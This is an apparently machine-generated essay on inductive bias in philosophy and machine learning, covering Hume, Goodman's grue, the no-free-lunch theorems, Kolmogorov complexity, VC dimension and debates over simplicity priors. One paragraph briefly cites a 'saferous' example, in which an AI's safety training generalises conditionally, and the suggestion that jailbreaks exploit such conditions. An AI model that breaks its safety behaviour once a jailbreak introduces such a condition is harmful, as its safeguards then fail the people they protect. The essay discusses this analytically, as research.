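# Simplicity and Resemblance in Inductive Inference, and How Learned Systems Generalise

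## Why learning from examples needs a prior preference

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A doctor who expects a drug to help the next patient because it helped the last hundred is reasoning inductively. A spam filter does something similar when it sorts a new email based on old ones. Philosophers discuss such reasoning as the problem of induction, and computer scientists study it in the theory of machine learning, where the reasoner is a program that adjusts itself to examples. Both face the difficulty that any finite set of observations fits many general rules that disagree about the next case. Whoever draws a conclusion must therefore favour some rules over others on grounds that the observations do not supply. Two old preferences of this sort are for the simpler rule (Occam's razor) and for treating like cases alike (analogy).

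### A function on nineteen numbers

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example small enough that the possible functions can be counted. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. A learner sees that it returns 4 for input 4, 8 for input 8, and 11 for input 11, and must predict what it returns for input 0.

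The three known pairs are the learner's training data. A hypothesis, also called a model or a function in machine learning, is a candidate rule that assigns an answer to every possible case. Here it is a complete table of 19 answers. The learner generalises if it answers correctly on cases outside the training data. People usually check this by keeping some pairs back as test data and comparing the learner's answers with them.

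Of the functions that fit the training data, as many give 9 or 17 for input 0 as give the natural guess, 0. The data fix three entries of the table and leave 16 open, each with 19 possible answers, so 19¹⁶ functions fit, about 288 quintillion. Whichever of the 19 answers we choose for input 0, 15 entries remain open, so 19¹⁵ of those functions give that answer, about 15 quintillion. In general, with n inputs, k possible answers and m observations, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit, and kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give any particular answer at any particular unseen input.

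One function that fits is f(x) = x, which predicts 0 for input 0. Another is x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (mod 19), where "mod 19" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 19. For input 4, the formula gives 64 − 64 − 24 + 9 = −15, and adding 19 gives 4, as required. The cubic also fits inputs 8 and 11, but it predicts 9 for input 0. Ebtekar and colleagues contrived it by taking x and adding (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which is zero at exactly the three observed inputs. It still fits the training data as well as f(x) = x does.

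One way to narrow the choice is to restrict the model class, which is the set of hypotheses a learner can choose from. If the learner may choose any polynomial up to a cubic, the class has 19⁴ = 130,321 members, of which 19 fit the three observations, and those 19 give 19 different answers for input 0. If the learner may choose only straight lines, the class has 361 members and only f(x) = x fits. Statistical learning theory gives a reason to prefer small classes. A class with high capacity, meaning one flexible enough to fit almost any data, can overfit, which means that its best hypothesis matches the training data but fails on new data. In a small class, performance on enough training data is a fair guide to performance on new data from the same source.

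This reasoning, though, depends on the size of the class and hardly at all on which functions are in it. Ebtekar and colleagues construct a rival class from all functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. It also has 361 members, and the only one that fits the data is the cubic that gives 9. They built this class after looking at the data, but if the true function happened to be the cubic, the straight lines would be the bad choice, and the arithmetic does not rule that out. "Prefer low-degree polynomials" is not a safe general rule either. A function that rounds its input down to a multiple of ten is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

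A prior, the probability a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, is a softer way to restrict the choice. Suppose the learner tries to be neutral and gives all 19¹⁹ functions the same prior probability. The three observations eliminate every function that conflicts with them and leave the rest equally probable, so each answer for input 0 still has probability 1/19, as it did at the start. Using test data to select a function does not solve this problem. If the learner draws at random from the functions that fit the observations until one passes the test, that function will be right on the training and test inputs but random on all the others.

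The neutral learner lacks an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the data equally well. A restricted model class or an unequal prior can supply one.

Testing also cannot distinguish between functions that differ only outside the range of the test inputs. Suppose a function returns x for every input up to 11 and 0 for every input above that. It fits the training data, and if the test inputs also come from the range 0 to 11, it will score as perfectly as f(x) = x. The two functions give different outputs only for inputs above 11, such as 12. A change between the kind of data a system was trained on and the kind it is later given is called a distribution shift, and performance after the change is called out-of-distribution performance.

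### Hume's problem and Goodman's addition to it

David Hume gave the classic statement of this difficulty in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*. Bread has nourished people in the past, so they expect the next loaf to do the same. Hume considers two kinds of argument that might support this inference. A demonstrative argument, like those in geometry, would have to show that it is contradictory for similar things to have different effects. Hume finds no contradiction, because he can imagine something that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every other respect, yet tastes of salt or feels like fire. An argument from experience already assumes that the future will conform to the past, so using one to establish that assumption is "evidently going in a circle".

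According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Hume did not dispute that people draw inductive inferences; he wanted to know what process of argument they rest on. Resemblance is central to his description of what people do: "From causes, which appear similar, we expect similar effects." He also saw that people don't rely much on a likeness at first sight. Eggs look as alike as anything does, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. People become confident after a long run of uniform trials, but Hume could find no reasoning that supports a conclusion from a hundred trials and not from a single one that is no different from the rest.

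Even if we grant, despite Hume's objection, that the future will resemble the past, we still need to know in what respect. In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this question hard to avoid by inventing the predicate "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and is observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and is not observed before that date. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well. But the first hypothesis implies that an emerald dug up after that date will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. A person's prediction depends on which predicate they "project", in Goodman's term, from observed cases to unobserved ones.

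Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. Let "bleen" apply to blue things observed by that date and green things not observed by then. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if observed by then and otherwise bleen.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, treat the riddle as a problem of describing induction rather than justifying it. Even if a reasoner knew that extending past patterns was legitimate, they would not know which pattern to extend, because the past always contains several. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes the same point about resemblance. Someone has to choose the respects in which the future is expected to resemble the past, and induction does not justify that choice. The function that returns x up to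 11 and 0 afterwards is a numerical version of grue.

Ebtekar and colleagues offer a version from AI safety. Suppose an AI system gives safe responses throughout training, and some condition also happens to hold throughout. Define "saferous" as safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. The developers have then trained the system on saferous responses just as much as on safe ones, but once the condition no longer holds, saferous responses are dangerous. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks, the prompts users write to get a language model to ignore its safety training, work by introducing a condition of this kind.

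### No free lunch

Theorists of machine learning have turned the counting argument into a family of results called "no free lunch" theorems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, summarise the version for questions with two possible answers, in which every learner gets exactly 50% of the unseen cases right when averaged over all possible problems. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, restates theorems he first published in the 1990s. He leaves out the training cases because a learner may get those right simply by memorising them.

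Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the result with a small example. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting. A rule might be to expect more of the same, to expect the opposite, or to say "tasty" every time. Every rule makes no mistakes in exactly one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the one that remains. By this count, a rule that bets against every pattern does as well as one that follows patterns.

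In *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, Lauc (2018) argues that researchers are wrong to present these theorems as a formal version of Hume's argument, and that the theorems instead formalise Goodman's riddle. This seems right for the plain counting argument, which compares rival continuations of the same data, as Goodman did, and does not involve circularity.

It is circular to say that a learner gets its preferences from experience, for example that people favour formulas like f(x) = x because such formulas have worked before. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to the series of past problems. Suppose a learner has faced a hundred problems on the numbers 0 to 18, eventually learned the whole function each time, and always found that it was f(x) = x. If each of the 19¹⁹ possible functions has a serial number, the history of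 problems is itself a function, from a problem's position in the series to the serial number of its solution. The learner knows a hundred values of this function and has to predict the next. The possible ways of continuing the series split equally over all 19¹⁹ candidates, just as the answers for input 0 did. To conclude that the 101st function will also be f(x) = x, the learner must already prefer series that stay constant to series that change.

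Evolution also depends on a prior preference, even though the earliest organisms presumably knew nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each wired to compute one function on the same 19 numbers. Each day brings one input, and a creature survives only if it returns that same number. After three days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those inputs correctly, but how many survive a new input on the fourth day depends entirely on the initial population. If all functions were equally common at the start, one survivor in 19 gets through, the same rate as guessing. More get through if simple functions were more common. They think simple functions were more common at the start of real life too, because molecules fall into simple computing arrangements more readily than into complicated ones, so natural selection would have worked on a bias it had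 not created.

### What the count takes for granted

All of these averages give every function the same weight, and that is an assumption like any other. The great majority of the 19¹⁹ tables have no pattern. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an early response by Rao and colleagues, who observed in 1995 that if every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, learning is impossible by definition. It is not very surprising, or very worrying, that all learners do equally badly in such a world. The philosopher Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, extends the point to endless sequences of events. Although there are uncountably many sequences in which an intelligent method of prediction has any chance of success, equal weighting gives them a total probability of zero, which amounts to near-total confidence that the world has no order.

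Wolpert rejects this criticism. He says the theorems do not assume a uniform world and use the equal average only to compare learners. Anyone who objects that the real world is not uniform still has to say how it is non-uniform. Averaging over all possible priors instead of all possible functions also produces a tie, because an algorithm that beats another on some priors loses to it correspondingly on the rest. Schurz replies that this average makes the same assumption, but about priors instead of functions. Let p be the probability that an event happens, and treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The expected value of p is then the integral of p from 0 to 1, which is 1/2, so the learner does no better than tossing a coin.

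Schurz has the better of this exchange, I think it fair to say on the arithmetic alone, but Wolpert keeps part of his point.

 

Showing that equal weights are arbitrary does not justify any particular set of unequal ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert is the one who must justify his weights, because his claim that all algorithms are equivalent depends on them and he has given no reason for them. They keep a weaker result that needs no weights, which is that any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. For example, if the true function is the cubic, a learner that always settles on the straight line fails and one that always settles on the cubic succeeds. This weaker result shows that every such learner has an inductive bias, but not that all biases are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend standard methods with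 guarantees relative to a chosen model class.

Many researchers defend a prior preference by appealing to how the world is structured. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), say it is clear that the world is "massively structured", and Goldblum and colleagues argue that the practical importance of the no-free-lunch theorems depends on how real problems are distributed and how well a learner's bias matches them. This is hard to dispute as an explanation of why some algorithms work better than others, but it is weaker as a justification, because all the evidence for structure comes from the past, and relying on it assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the circularity Hume identified. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also objects that taking the success of machine learning as evidence that the world is simple reverses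 the argument, since that success was what needed explaining.

So a learner has to prefer some hypotheses over others, but the counting argument doesn't determine which. Simplicity is the preference with the most advocates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* describes the view that when several theories fit the evidence and are otherwise equal, scientists should choose the simplest, and cites curve-fitting as the most common illustration. Some philosophers consider a bias towards simpler hypotheses fundamental to inductive reasoning in general. Ebtekar and colleagues defend a related idea, a form of Solomonoff induction, which favours short computer programs. On the 19 numbers, a bias towards shorter formulas picks f(x) = x and predicts 0.

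The other candidate is resemblance, the habit Hume described. A learner with a resemblance bias gives a new case the same answer as the most similar known cases. The known input closest to 0 is 4, and its answer was 4, so a learner that copies the nearest neighbour predicts 4, while the one that prefers short formulas predicts 0. A resemblance learner could also predict 0 by using a different similarity, that each known input was returned unchanged, but then we would need a reason why that similarity matters more than closeness.

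## What makes one hypothesis simpler than another

Scientists who agree that simplicity matters have often disagreed about which theory is simpler, though some cases seem obvious, such as f(x) = x compared with a cubic contrived to pass through the same three points. In Copernicus's theory the planets moved in perfect circles, with smaller circles called epicycles added, and in Kepler's they moved in ellipses. Galileo thought circles were simpler, but Kepler stressed that ellipses required far fewer orbits and let him reduce all planetary motion to three laws. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives this example, lists ten common ways of calling a theory simple, and a theory can do well on one and badly on another. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards hypotheses that are simple by a stated measure, so a learner's bias depends on which measure it uses.

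### Entities and principles

Philosophers usually distinguish parsimony from elegance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* defines parsimony as the number of kinds of entity that a theory postulates, and elegance as the number and conciseness of its basic principles. On the standard account, from the philosopher W. V. Quine, a theory is committed to a kind of thing if it entails that such things exist. A theory is more parsimonious than one that has all the same commitments and some extra ones. Materialism about the mind, for example, is more parsimonious than dualism, which adds mental things to physical ones.

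Usually, each of two rival theories postulates something that the other lacks. Judging which is simpler then means counting the kinds of thing each postulates, and the count depends on how we divide up the world. For instance, it is unclear whether a new subatomic particle made of known parts in a new arrangement would be a new kind.

Parsimony and elegance also tend to conflict. Astronomers postulated Neptune before they could observe it, because it explained irregularities in the orbits of other planets. This added an object to the solar system but let them avoid complicating the laws of celestial mechanics. However, Neptune was another planet, not a new kind of thing, so postulating it was less parsimonious only if we count individual objects.

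Parsimony can't help a learner choose between f(x) = x and the cubic, since neither postulates any entities. We need measures of simplicity that apply to formulas and functions.

### Parameters and capacity

A parameter is a number that a family of hypotheses leaves open, to be estimated from data. Straight lines, y = a + bx, have two parameters, and parabolas, y = a + bx + cx², have three. The philosopher Karl Popper connected the number of parameters with how easily data can refute a claim. Some line passes through any two points, so it takes at least three points to refute the claim that a relationship is linear, and at least four to refute the claim that it is parabolic. But this comparison only works for families. A particular line or parabola has no open parameters, so a single point can refute it.

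Counting parameters also doesn't distinguish the two small classes on the numbers 0 to 18, because the straight lines and the rival class x³ − 4x² + ax + b each have two free coefficients.

Families with the same number of parameters can also differ in how wide a range of data they can fit. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, describes two models of how the perceived strength of a stimulus, such as brightness, depends on its physical intensity. Stevens's model is y = axᵇ and Fechner's is y = a ln(x + b), each with random noise added. When Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's model and fitted both models to each sample, Stevens's model still fitted better in 67% of them.

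Capacity measures this flexibility directly. For hypotheses that answer yes or no, the standard measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) defines in terms of shattering. A class of hypotheses "shatters" a set of m points if, for each of the 2ᵐ ways of labelling those points yes or no, some hypothesis in the class gives exactly that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if the class shatters sets of any size.

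Suppose each hypothesis is a straight line on a flat page that labels points "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight possible labellings, and some line produces each one. For any four points, at least one labelling is impossible. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from all of them. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 3.

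A family with only one parameter can have infinite VC dimension. Suppose a hypothesis labels a number x "yes" if sin(ax) is positive and "no" if it is negative, where a is the only parameter. We want to label 0.1 "no", 0.01 "yes" and 0.001 "no". Setting a = 1011π makes ax equal to 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. The sine repeats every 2π, so these are equivalent to 1.1π, 0.11π and 1.011π. The sine is positive between 0 and π and negative between π and 2π, which gives the labels we want. The digits of 1011 encode these labels. The last digit is always 1, and reading leftwards from there, a 1 means "no" and a 0 means "yes". Adding the point 0.0001 takes one more digit, and we can keep adding points this way without limit. This family is therefore simpler than the straight lines by parameter count but maximally complex by capacity.

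### Description length

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen began publishing on in 1978, treats learning as data compression. Any regularity in data can be used to describe the data more briefly, so a learner that finds more regularity can compress them further. In its earliest form, the principle uses a two-part code. The best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data given the hypothesis. A hypothesis that fits well makes the second part short, because that part only has to record the hypothesis's errors.

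Each number from 0 to 18 takes log₂ 19 bits, or about 4.25, so writing out the three observed answers takes 12.7 bits. Suppose we describe a polynomial by listing its coefficients, and ignore the few bits needed to state its degree. A straight line has two coefficients, which take 8.5 bits, and f(x) = x gives all three answers exactly, so it needs no further bits. The cubic has four coefficients, which take 17 bits, more than writing out the answers with no hypothesis.

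The code also allows for errors. Suppose nine of ten observations fit f(x) = x and one does not. We can state the line in 8.5 bits, identify the exception in 3.3 bits and give its answer in 4.25, for a total of about 16. A polynomial that passes through all ten points has degree nine and needs ten coefficients, or 42.5 bits, so the line with one exception has the shorter description.

A hypothesis can also compress data without predicting any particular item. One of Grünwald's examples is a sequence of 10,000 bits with about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern. Suppose it has exactly 2,000 1s. The first part of the code states that number, which takes at most 14 bits. The second part gives the sequence's position in a list of all sequences of that length with 2,000 1s, a method that *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* also uses. The position takes about 7,200 bits, so the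 full code is more than a quarter shorter than the original sequence.

All of these totals depend on the code for hypotheses. Suppose the code describes functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b by stating a and b, and gives every other function a longer description. The cubic then takes 8.5 bits and f(x) = x takes more. Grünwald acknowledges this problem with the two-part code, since any hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another.

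### The shortest program and the choice of language

One way to make the choice of code less arbitrary is to use a language that can express any pattern a computer can produce. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts, on a chosen universal computer (one that can run any program, given a suitable translation). A short loop can print "0001" 2,500 times, so the resulting 10,000-bit string has very low complexity. The shortest program that prints a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses will almost certainly be about as long as the record. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every string, so in practice people use estimates or more limited codes.

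The coin also shows why we need to distinguish the complexity of data from the complexity of a hypothesis about them. The record of tosses is as complex as a string can be, but "each toss has an even chance of heads" is a short hypothesis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions such cases as an objection to measuring theories by how far they compress data, because an intuitively simple theory of the coin does not compress the tosses at all.

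Kolmogorov complexity still depends on the choice of computer, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Write K_U(x) for the complexity of a string x on computer U, and K_V(x) for its complexity on computer V. The theorem states that for any two universal computers there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The constant depends on U and V but not on x. An interpreter is a program that lets U run programs written for V. Putting it in front of the shortest program for x on V gives a program that prints x on U. This program is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same argument works with U and V swapped.

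People often take the theorem to mean that the choice of language hardly matters, and for long strings this is right in one sense. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that if we fix two computers and then look at longer and longer stretches of a sequence, the two complexities per symbol converge, because a fixed difference shrinks relative to the growing length. But if we start with a particular sequence and choose the computers afterwards, its two complexities can differ by any amount.

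It is easy to build a computer that reverses a ranking. Suppose a computer V reads the first bit of its program. If that bit is 1, V prints the cubic's table of 19 answers and halts. If it is 0, V runs the rest of the program as U would. V is universal, and no string is more than one bit more complex on V than on U. But on V the cubic has a complexity of one bit, and f(x) = x has more. The invariance theorem still holds for U and V, with a constant big enough to cover the cubic's table. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) gives a similar example, a machine on which a string of zeros is more complex than any other string of its length.

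Most people would call V a cheat, and Andrei Kolmogorov expected the estimates from reasonable choices of computer to differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands" (quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, 2008). That is a small difference for a long book. But the three observations take only 12.7 bits to write out in full, and even a complete table of 19 answers takes only 81, so a difference of hundreds of bits is more than enough to reverse any ranking. The theorem therefore gives a learner with a small data set no reason to prefer f(x) = x to the cubic.

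How simple a hypothesis looks also depends on the mathematical notation. The equation r = a looks simpler than x² + y² = a², but both describe the same circle, one in polar coordinates and the other in Cartesian ones. Which of two verbal hypotheses is shorter depends on the vocabulary, as Goodman's "grue" and "bleen" show.

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that we can describe any prior as a preference for simplicity. For any prior, there is a code in which a hypothesis with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, rounded up. Someone who gives the cubic a prior probability of 1/2 can say that they favour short descriptions, in a language where the cubic takes one bit. The advice to prefer the simpler hypothesis is therefore incomplete until we specify a language, and that choice can by itself determine which hypothesis counts as simpler.

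Changing the language can make any one hypothesis short, but not all of them at once. There are only about two million strings of 20 bits or fewer, while there are about 2 × 10²⁴ functions on the numbers 0 to 18. So in any language, at most about one function in a quintillion has a description of 20 bits or fewer.

### Small weights and smoothness

People who study neural networks often measure simplicity by the size of a model's weights, the adjustable numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. The usual measure is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the answer 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit. The norm is smallest when both weights are 1. Their squares then add up to 2, while the squares of 2 and 0, for example, add up to 4. If we instead counted how many inputs the model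 uses, the weights 2 and 0 would be simpler.

The norm also depends on units. If x₁ is a length in centimetres and we record it in millimetres instead, the same example has x₁ = 10, and the smallest weights that fit are about 0.198 and 0.0198. For a new case with the same length but x₂ = 0, the model trained in centimetres predicts 1, and the one trained in millimetres predicts 1.98. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* concludes from this kind of dependence that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias. Anyone who defends a preference for small weights has to explain why weights should be small in that particular parametrisation.

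Smoothness is a related measure. Roughly, a smooth function changes slowly as its input changes, but which of two functions is smoother can depend on how we add up the changes. On the whole numbers from 0 to 18, the function that rounds its input down to a multiple of ten has a single jump of 10, while f(x) = x has 18 steps of 1. If we square the steps before adding them, the totals are 100 and 18, so f(x) = x is smoother. If we add the steps without squaring, the totals are 10 and 18, so the rounding function is smoother.

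### Simple classes and simple hypotheses

Capacity is a property of a class of hypotheses, whereas description length, Kolmogorov complexity, smoothness and the size of the weights are properties of a single hypothesis. The two kinds of property are easy to confuse because limiting description length also limits capacity, though the reverse doesn't hold. Few hypotheses have short descriptions in any given language, so a class that contains only those hypotheses must be small, and small classes have low capacity.

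The converse is false, because a class can have low capacity even if every hypothesis in it is complex. The rival class is an example. Each of its members is a straight line plus x³ − 4x². If we subtract x³ − 4x² from every observed answer, fitting the rival class becomes the same task as fitting a straight line, so the two classes are equally flexible. For any two observations with different inputs, each class has exactly one member that fits. Yet every one of the 361 functions in the rival class is a cubic, with a longer formula than any straight line in the ordinary notation.

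In 1978, Judea Pearl published a paper that linked the simplicity of hypotheses to their credibility. Sterkenburg reports that Pearl called simplicity "only incidental to the analysis", because any other class with the same number of hypotheses would have given the same results.

Belonging to a simple class also doesn't make a hypothesis simple, because every hypothesis belongs to one. For example, the class whose only member is the cubic has a VC dimension of 0. To rank single hypotheses by their classes, we must first choose the classes and their order, and "lines, then parabolas, then cubics" is a choice of language like any other.

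An advantage of capacity is that it depends only on which labellings the class can produce, not on how the hypotheses are written. Rissanen used this kind of independence from notation when he revised the minimum description length principle. According to Grünwald, the refined version assigns a code to a whole family of hypotheses instead of to each one, and penalises the family for its ability to fit random data. When Stevens's and Fechner's models fit equally well, this method selects Fechner's, because that model can fit fewer patterns.

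The theorems that connect simplicity with reliable prediction concern the capacity of a whole class of hypotheses, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* reports finding no comparable theorem for single hypotheses. The model classes of neural networks often have enough capacity to fit randomly chosen labels, so researchers who say that such a network has a simplicity bias mean that training tends to select, from the many functions that fit the data, one with small weights, a smooth shape or a short description.

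## Are simpler hypotheses more likely to be true?

Preferring a simpler hypothesis can mean believing it or only working with it. Navigators often treat the Earth as a perfect sphere because this makes their calculations easier, although they know it is slightly flattened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes epistemic rules, about which theory to believe, from methodological rules, about which theory to adopt for scientific work. A methodological rule favouring simplicity is fairly easy to defend, since simple theories are easier to use, but an epistemic one needs some reason to think that simpler theories are more likely to be true. The philosopher Elliott Sober, quoted in Belot's *Sober as a Judge*, calls it a hard problem to explain why the simplicity of a theory "tells you anything about the way the world is".

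The epistemic rule follows from logic in one kind of case. Quantum mechanics alone is more probable than quantum mechanics plus the claim that unicorns exist, because an extra claim adds a way to be wrong. But this only supports leaving unicorns out of the theory. "Quantum mechanics is true and there are no unicorns" also makes an extra claim, so logic gives no reason to believe it either. Scientists who cut an entity from a theory usually also deny that it exists, which requires a further argument.

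### Simplicity as a first principle

The British philosopher Richard Swinburne defends a bold form of the epistemic rule. He holds that, among hypotheses that do equally well in other respects, the simplest is the most likely to be true. He considers this a fundamental a priori principle, which doesn't rest on experience or on anything more basic. The claim is comparative, so the simplest hypothesis might still be improbable, as long as each of its rivals is more improbable.

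Swinburne (2012), in *Bayes, God, and the Multiverse*, argues by elimination that simplicity makes a hypothesis more probable. He says a hypothesis is more probable if it leads us to expect the evidence, if its rivals do not, if it fits with what we know about other matters, if it claims little, and if it is simple. Infinitely many hypotheses can predict the evidence equally well and claim equally much, yet disagree about the future. He thinks fit with other knowledge also depends on simplicity, since a hypothesis fits when it and that knowledge together make a simple picture. So if we are ever right to think one of these hypotheses more probable than another, simplicity must be the reason.

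Swinburne's examples in *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe* (2010) are persuasive. If three pages of a connected argument turn up in an ancient library in similar handwriting, one author is a better guess than three who each wrote the same argument and each left a different page. Physicists prefer a law of gravity that uses the square of the distance to one whose exponent differs from 2 only in the eleventh decimal place, though no measurement could tell them apart. They also prefer general relativity to a theory that agrees with it until tomorrow, when the galaxies reach a certain average distance apart, and then follows different equations.

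Critics reply that Swinburne has described the preference for simpler hypotheses without defending it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his argument will hardly convince people who don't find the link between simplicity and truth obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it can be hard to tell an a priori defence from no defence.

Göhner, Kaiser and Suhm (2008), in *Is Simplicity an Adequate Criterion of Theory Choice?*, object to the step about fit. They grant that the theory that best fits accepted theories also makes the simplest total picture, but they deny that fit is therefore just simplicity. Physicists use accepted theories to work out how to build a particle detector and which results matter. The bending of light by the Sun counted heavily in favour of general relativity because it conflicted with accepted physics. This is a fair description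 of how scientists work, but the same problem arises for the accepted theories. They have rivals that make the same predictions until tomorrow, and as Swinburne points out, a rival to general relativity would fit those rivals very well.

Swinburne's argument seems to show that we need some preference that goes beyond the evidence. It is less clear that this must be a preference for simplicity, since a learner that follows resemblance also goes beyond its evidence. His measure of simplicity raises another difficulty because it favours properties that people can readily observe. He prefers "green" to "grue" because we recognise green things by their similarity to other green things, but also need to know the date to recognise grue ones. This gives a way to choose between Goodman's two languages, but it makes the probability of a hypothesis about emeralds depend on human eyesight, which seems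 to have no bearing on what colour emeralds are.

### The record of science

Albert Einstein thought that experience had justified the preference for simpler hypotheses. He wrote that the success of physics entitles us to believe that nature is "the realisation of the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas". Spelled out, the argument is that simple theories have succeeded more often than complicated ones, that success is a sign of at least approximate truth, and that the pattern will continue.

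The record is more mixed than Einstein's remark implies. Early in the twentieth century, physicists thought that matter consisted only of protons and electrons, but they later had to add neutrons, neutrinos and two nuclear forces. In biology, Darwin and Wallace argued that some species found on both sides of an ocean had crossed it on rare journeys by wind, current and floating ice. Their opponents postulated sunken land bridges and, in the 1950s, moving land masses. Darwin's side postulated less, but geologists have since established that continents move. The biologist Francis Crick thought Occam's razor useful in physics but "a very dangerous implement in biology".

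Counting successes is also not enough. Even if every successful theory in a field has some simple feature, most theories with that feature may have failed, and historians would have to count those too. Scientists may also have worked mainly on problems with simple answers. Even a perfect record could not establish that simpler theories will keep succeeding, because extending the record to new cases relies on a preference that past experience cannot supply.

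Scientists may find it easier to learn narrower preferences from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a world in which all the basic constituents of matter come in pairs. Scientists there might well learn to prefer hypotheses that posit pairs, even when a single object would explain the data. On this view, the right preference depends on the subject.

### Justifying simplicity case by case

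Sober defends a view of this kind. Velasco, reviewing his work, describes how he gave up on a single general account of simplicity in the late 1980s. In *Let's razor Ockham's razor* (Sober, 1990) he starts from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once we have evidence E:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior. P(E|H) is the likelihood, the probability that E would occur if H were true. When we compare two hypotheses on the same evidence, P(E) is the same for both, so only the priors and likelihoods matter. Simplicity does not appear in the formula, so it can make a hypothesis more probable only by raising its prior or its likelihood. Sober argues that facts about the subject matter determine whether it does.

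He illustrates the effect on priors with musk oxen. When wolves attack, the adult males form a ring around the females and young. Some biologists explained this by group selection, saying that herds with this habit outlasted herds without it. In 1966 George Williams proposed a more parsimonious explanation, that each animal does what is best for itself. On his account, a large male can fight wolves, but smaller animals do better to retreat behind him. Both hypotheses would account for the ring, so their likelihoods are equal.

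Sober thinks the real case for Williams's explanation is biological. A habit that harms the individual and helps the group can spread only if groups differ enough, and if they die out and found new groups fast enough. Williams believed that few populations meet these conditions, which gives group selection a low prior probability. But that is no longer a reason to reject group selection once biologists find a species that meets the conditions, and some have argued that many insects do.

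His example for likelihoods is a family tree. Pigeons and sparrows have wings and iguanas do not, and biologists assume that the common ancestor of all three had none. A single change can explain this if the two birds are closest relatives, but at least two are needed if sparrows and iguanas are. Suppose each branch has a 10% chance of ending in a different state (wings or no wings) from the one it started in. Summed over all the ways to reach it, the observed pattern has a probability of 0.081 on the tree that pairs the birds and 0.009 on the tree that pairs sparrows with iguanas, so the more parsimonious tree has nine times the likelihood.

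With a 50% chance of change on every branch, both trees give the pattern a probability of 0.125, so the pattern favours neither. It can even favour the second tree if wings are very unlikely to evolve along the branches leading to the birds in the first tree but quite likely to evolve along their two separate branches in the second. Parsimony is therefore a good guide here only under certain assumptions about evolution. More generally, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science argues that where Occam's razor is plausible, it usually has a deeper justification that depends on empirical assumptions.

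Sober's examples convincingly describe how biologists argue, but the local facts in those arguments also have to be inferred. Biologists use other data to estimate how often wings evolve, and those data also fit many hypotheses, so each local justification relies on an earlier choice among hypotheses. Sober insists that nobody can derive priors from ignorance alone. His view helps scientists find reasons once they have some background knowledge, but it leaves open what a reasoner with none should do.

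### Is a straight line more probable than a parabola?

The British scientist Harold Jeffreys built the preference for simplicity into the prior. He wrote each law as a differential equation, which describes a quantity by its rates of change, and gave it the prior probability 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the order of the equation plus its degree plus the absolute values of its coefficients. Straight lines satisfy d²y/dx² = 0 because their slope never changes. This equation has order 2, degree 1 and a coefficient of 1, so k is 4 and the prior is 1/16. Parabolas satisfy d³y/dx³ = 0, which has order 3, so k is 5 and the prior is 1/32.

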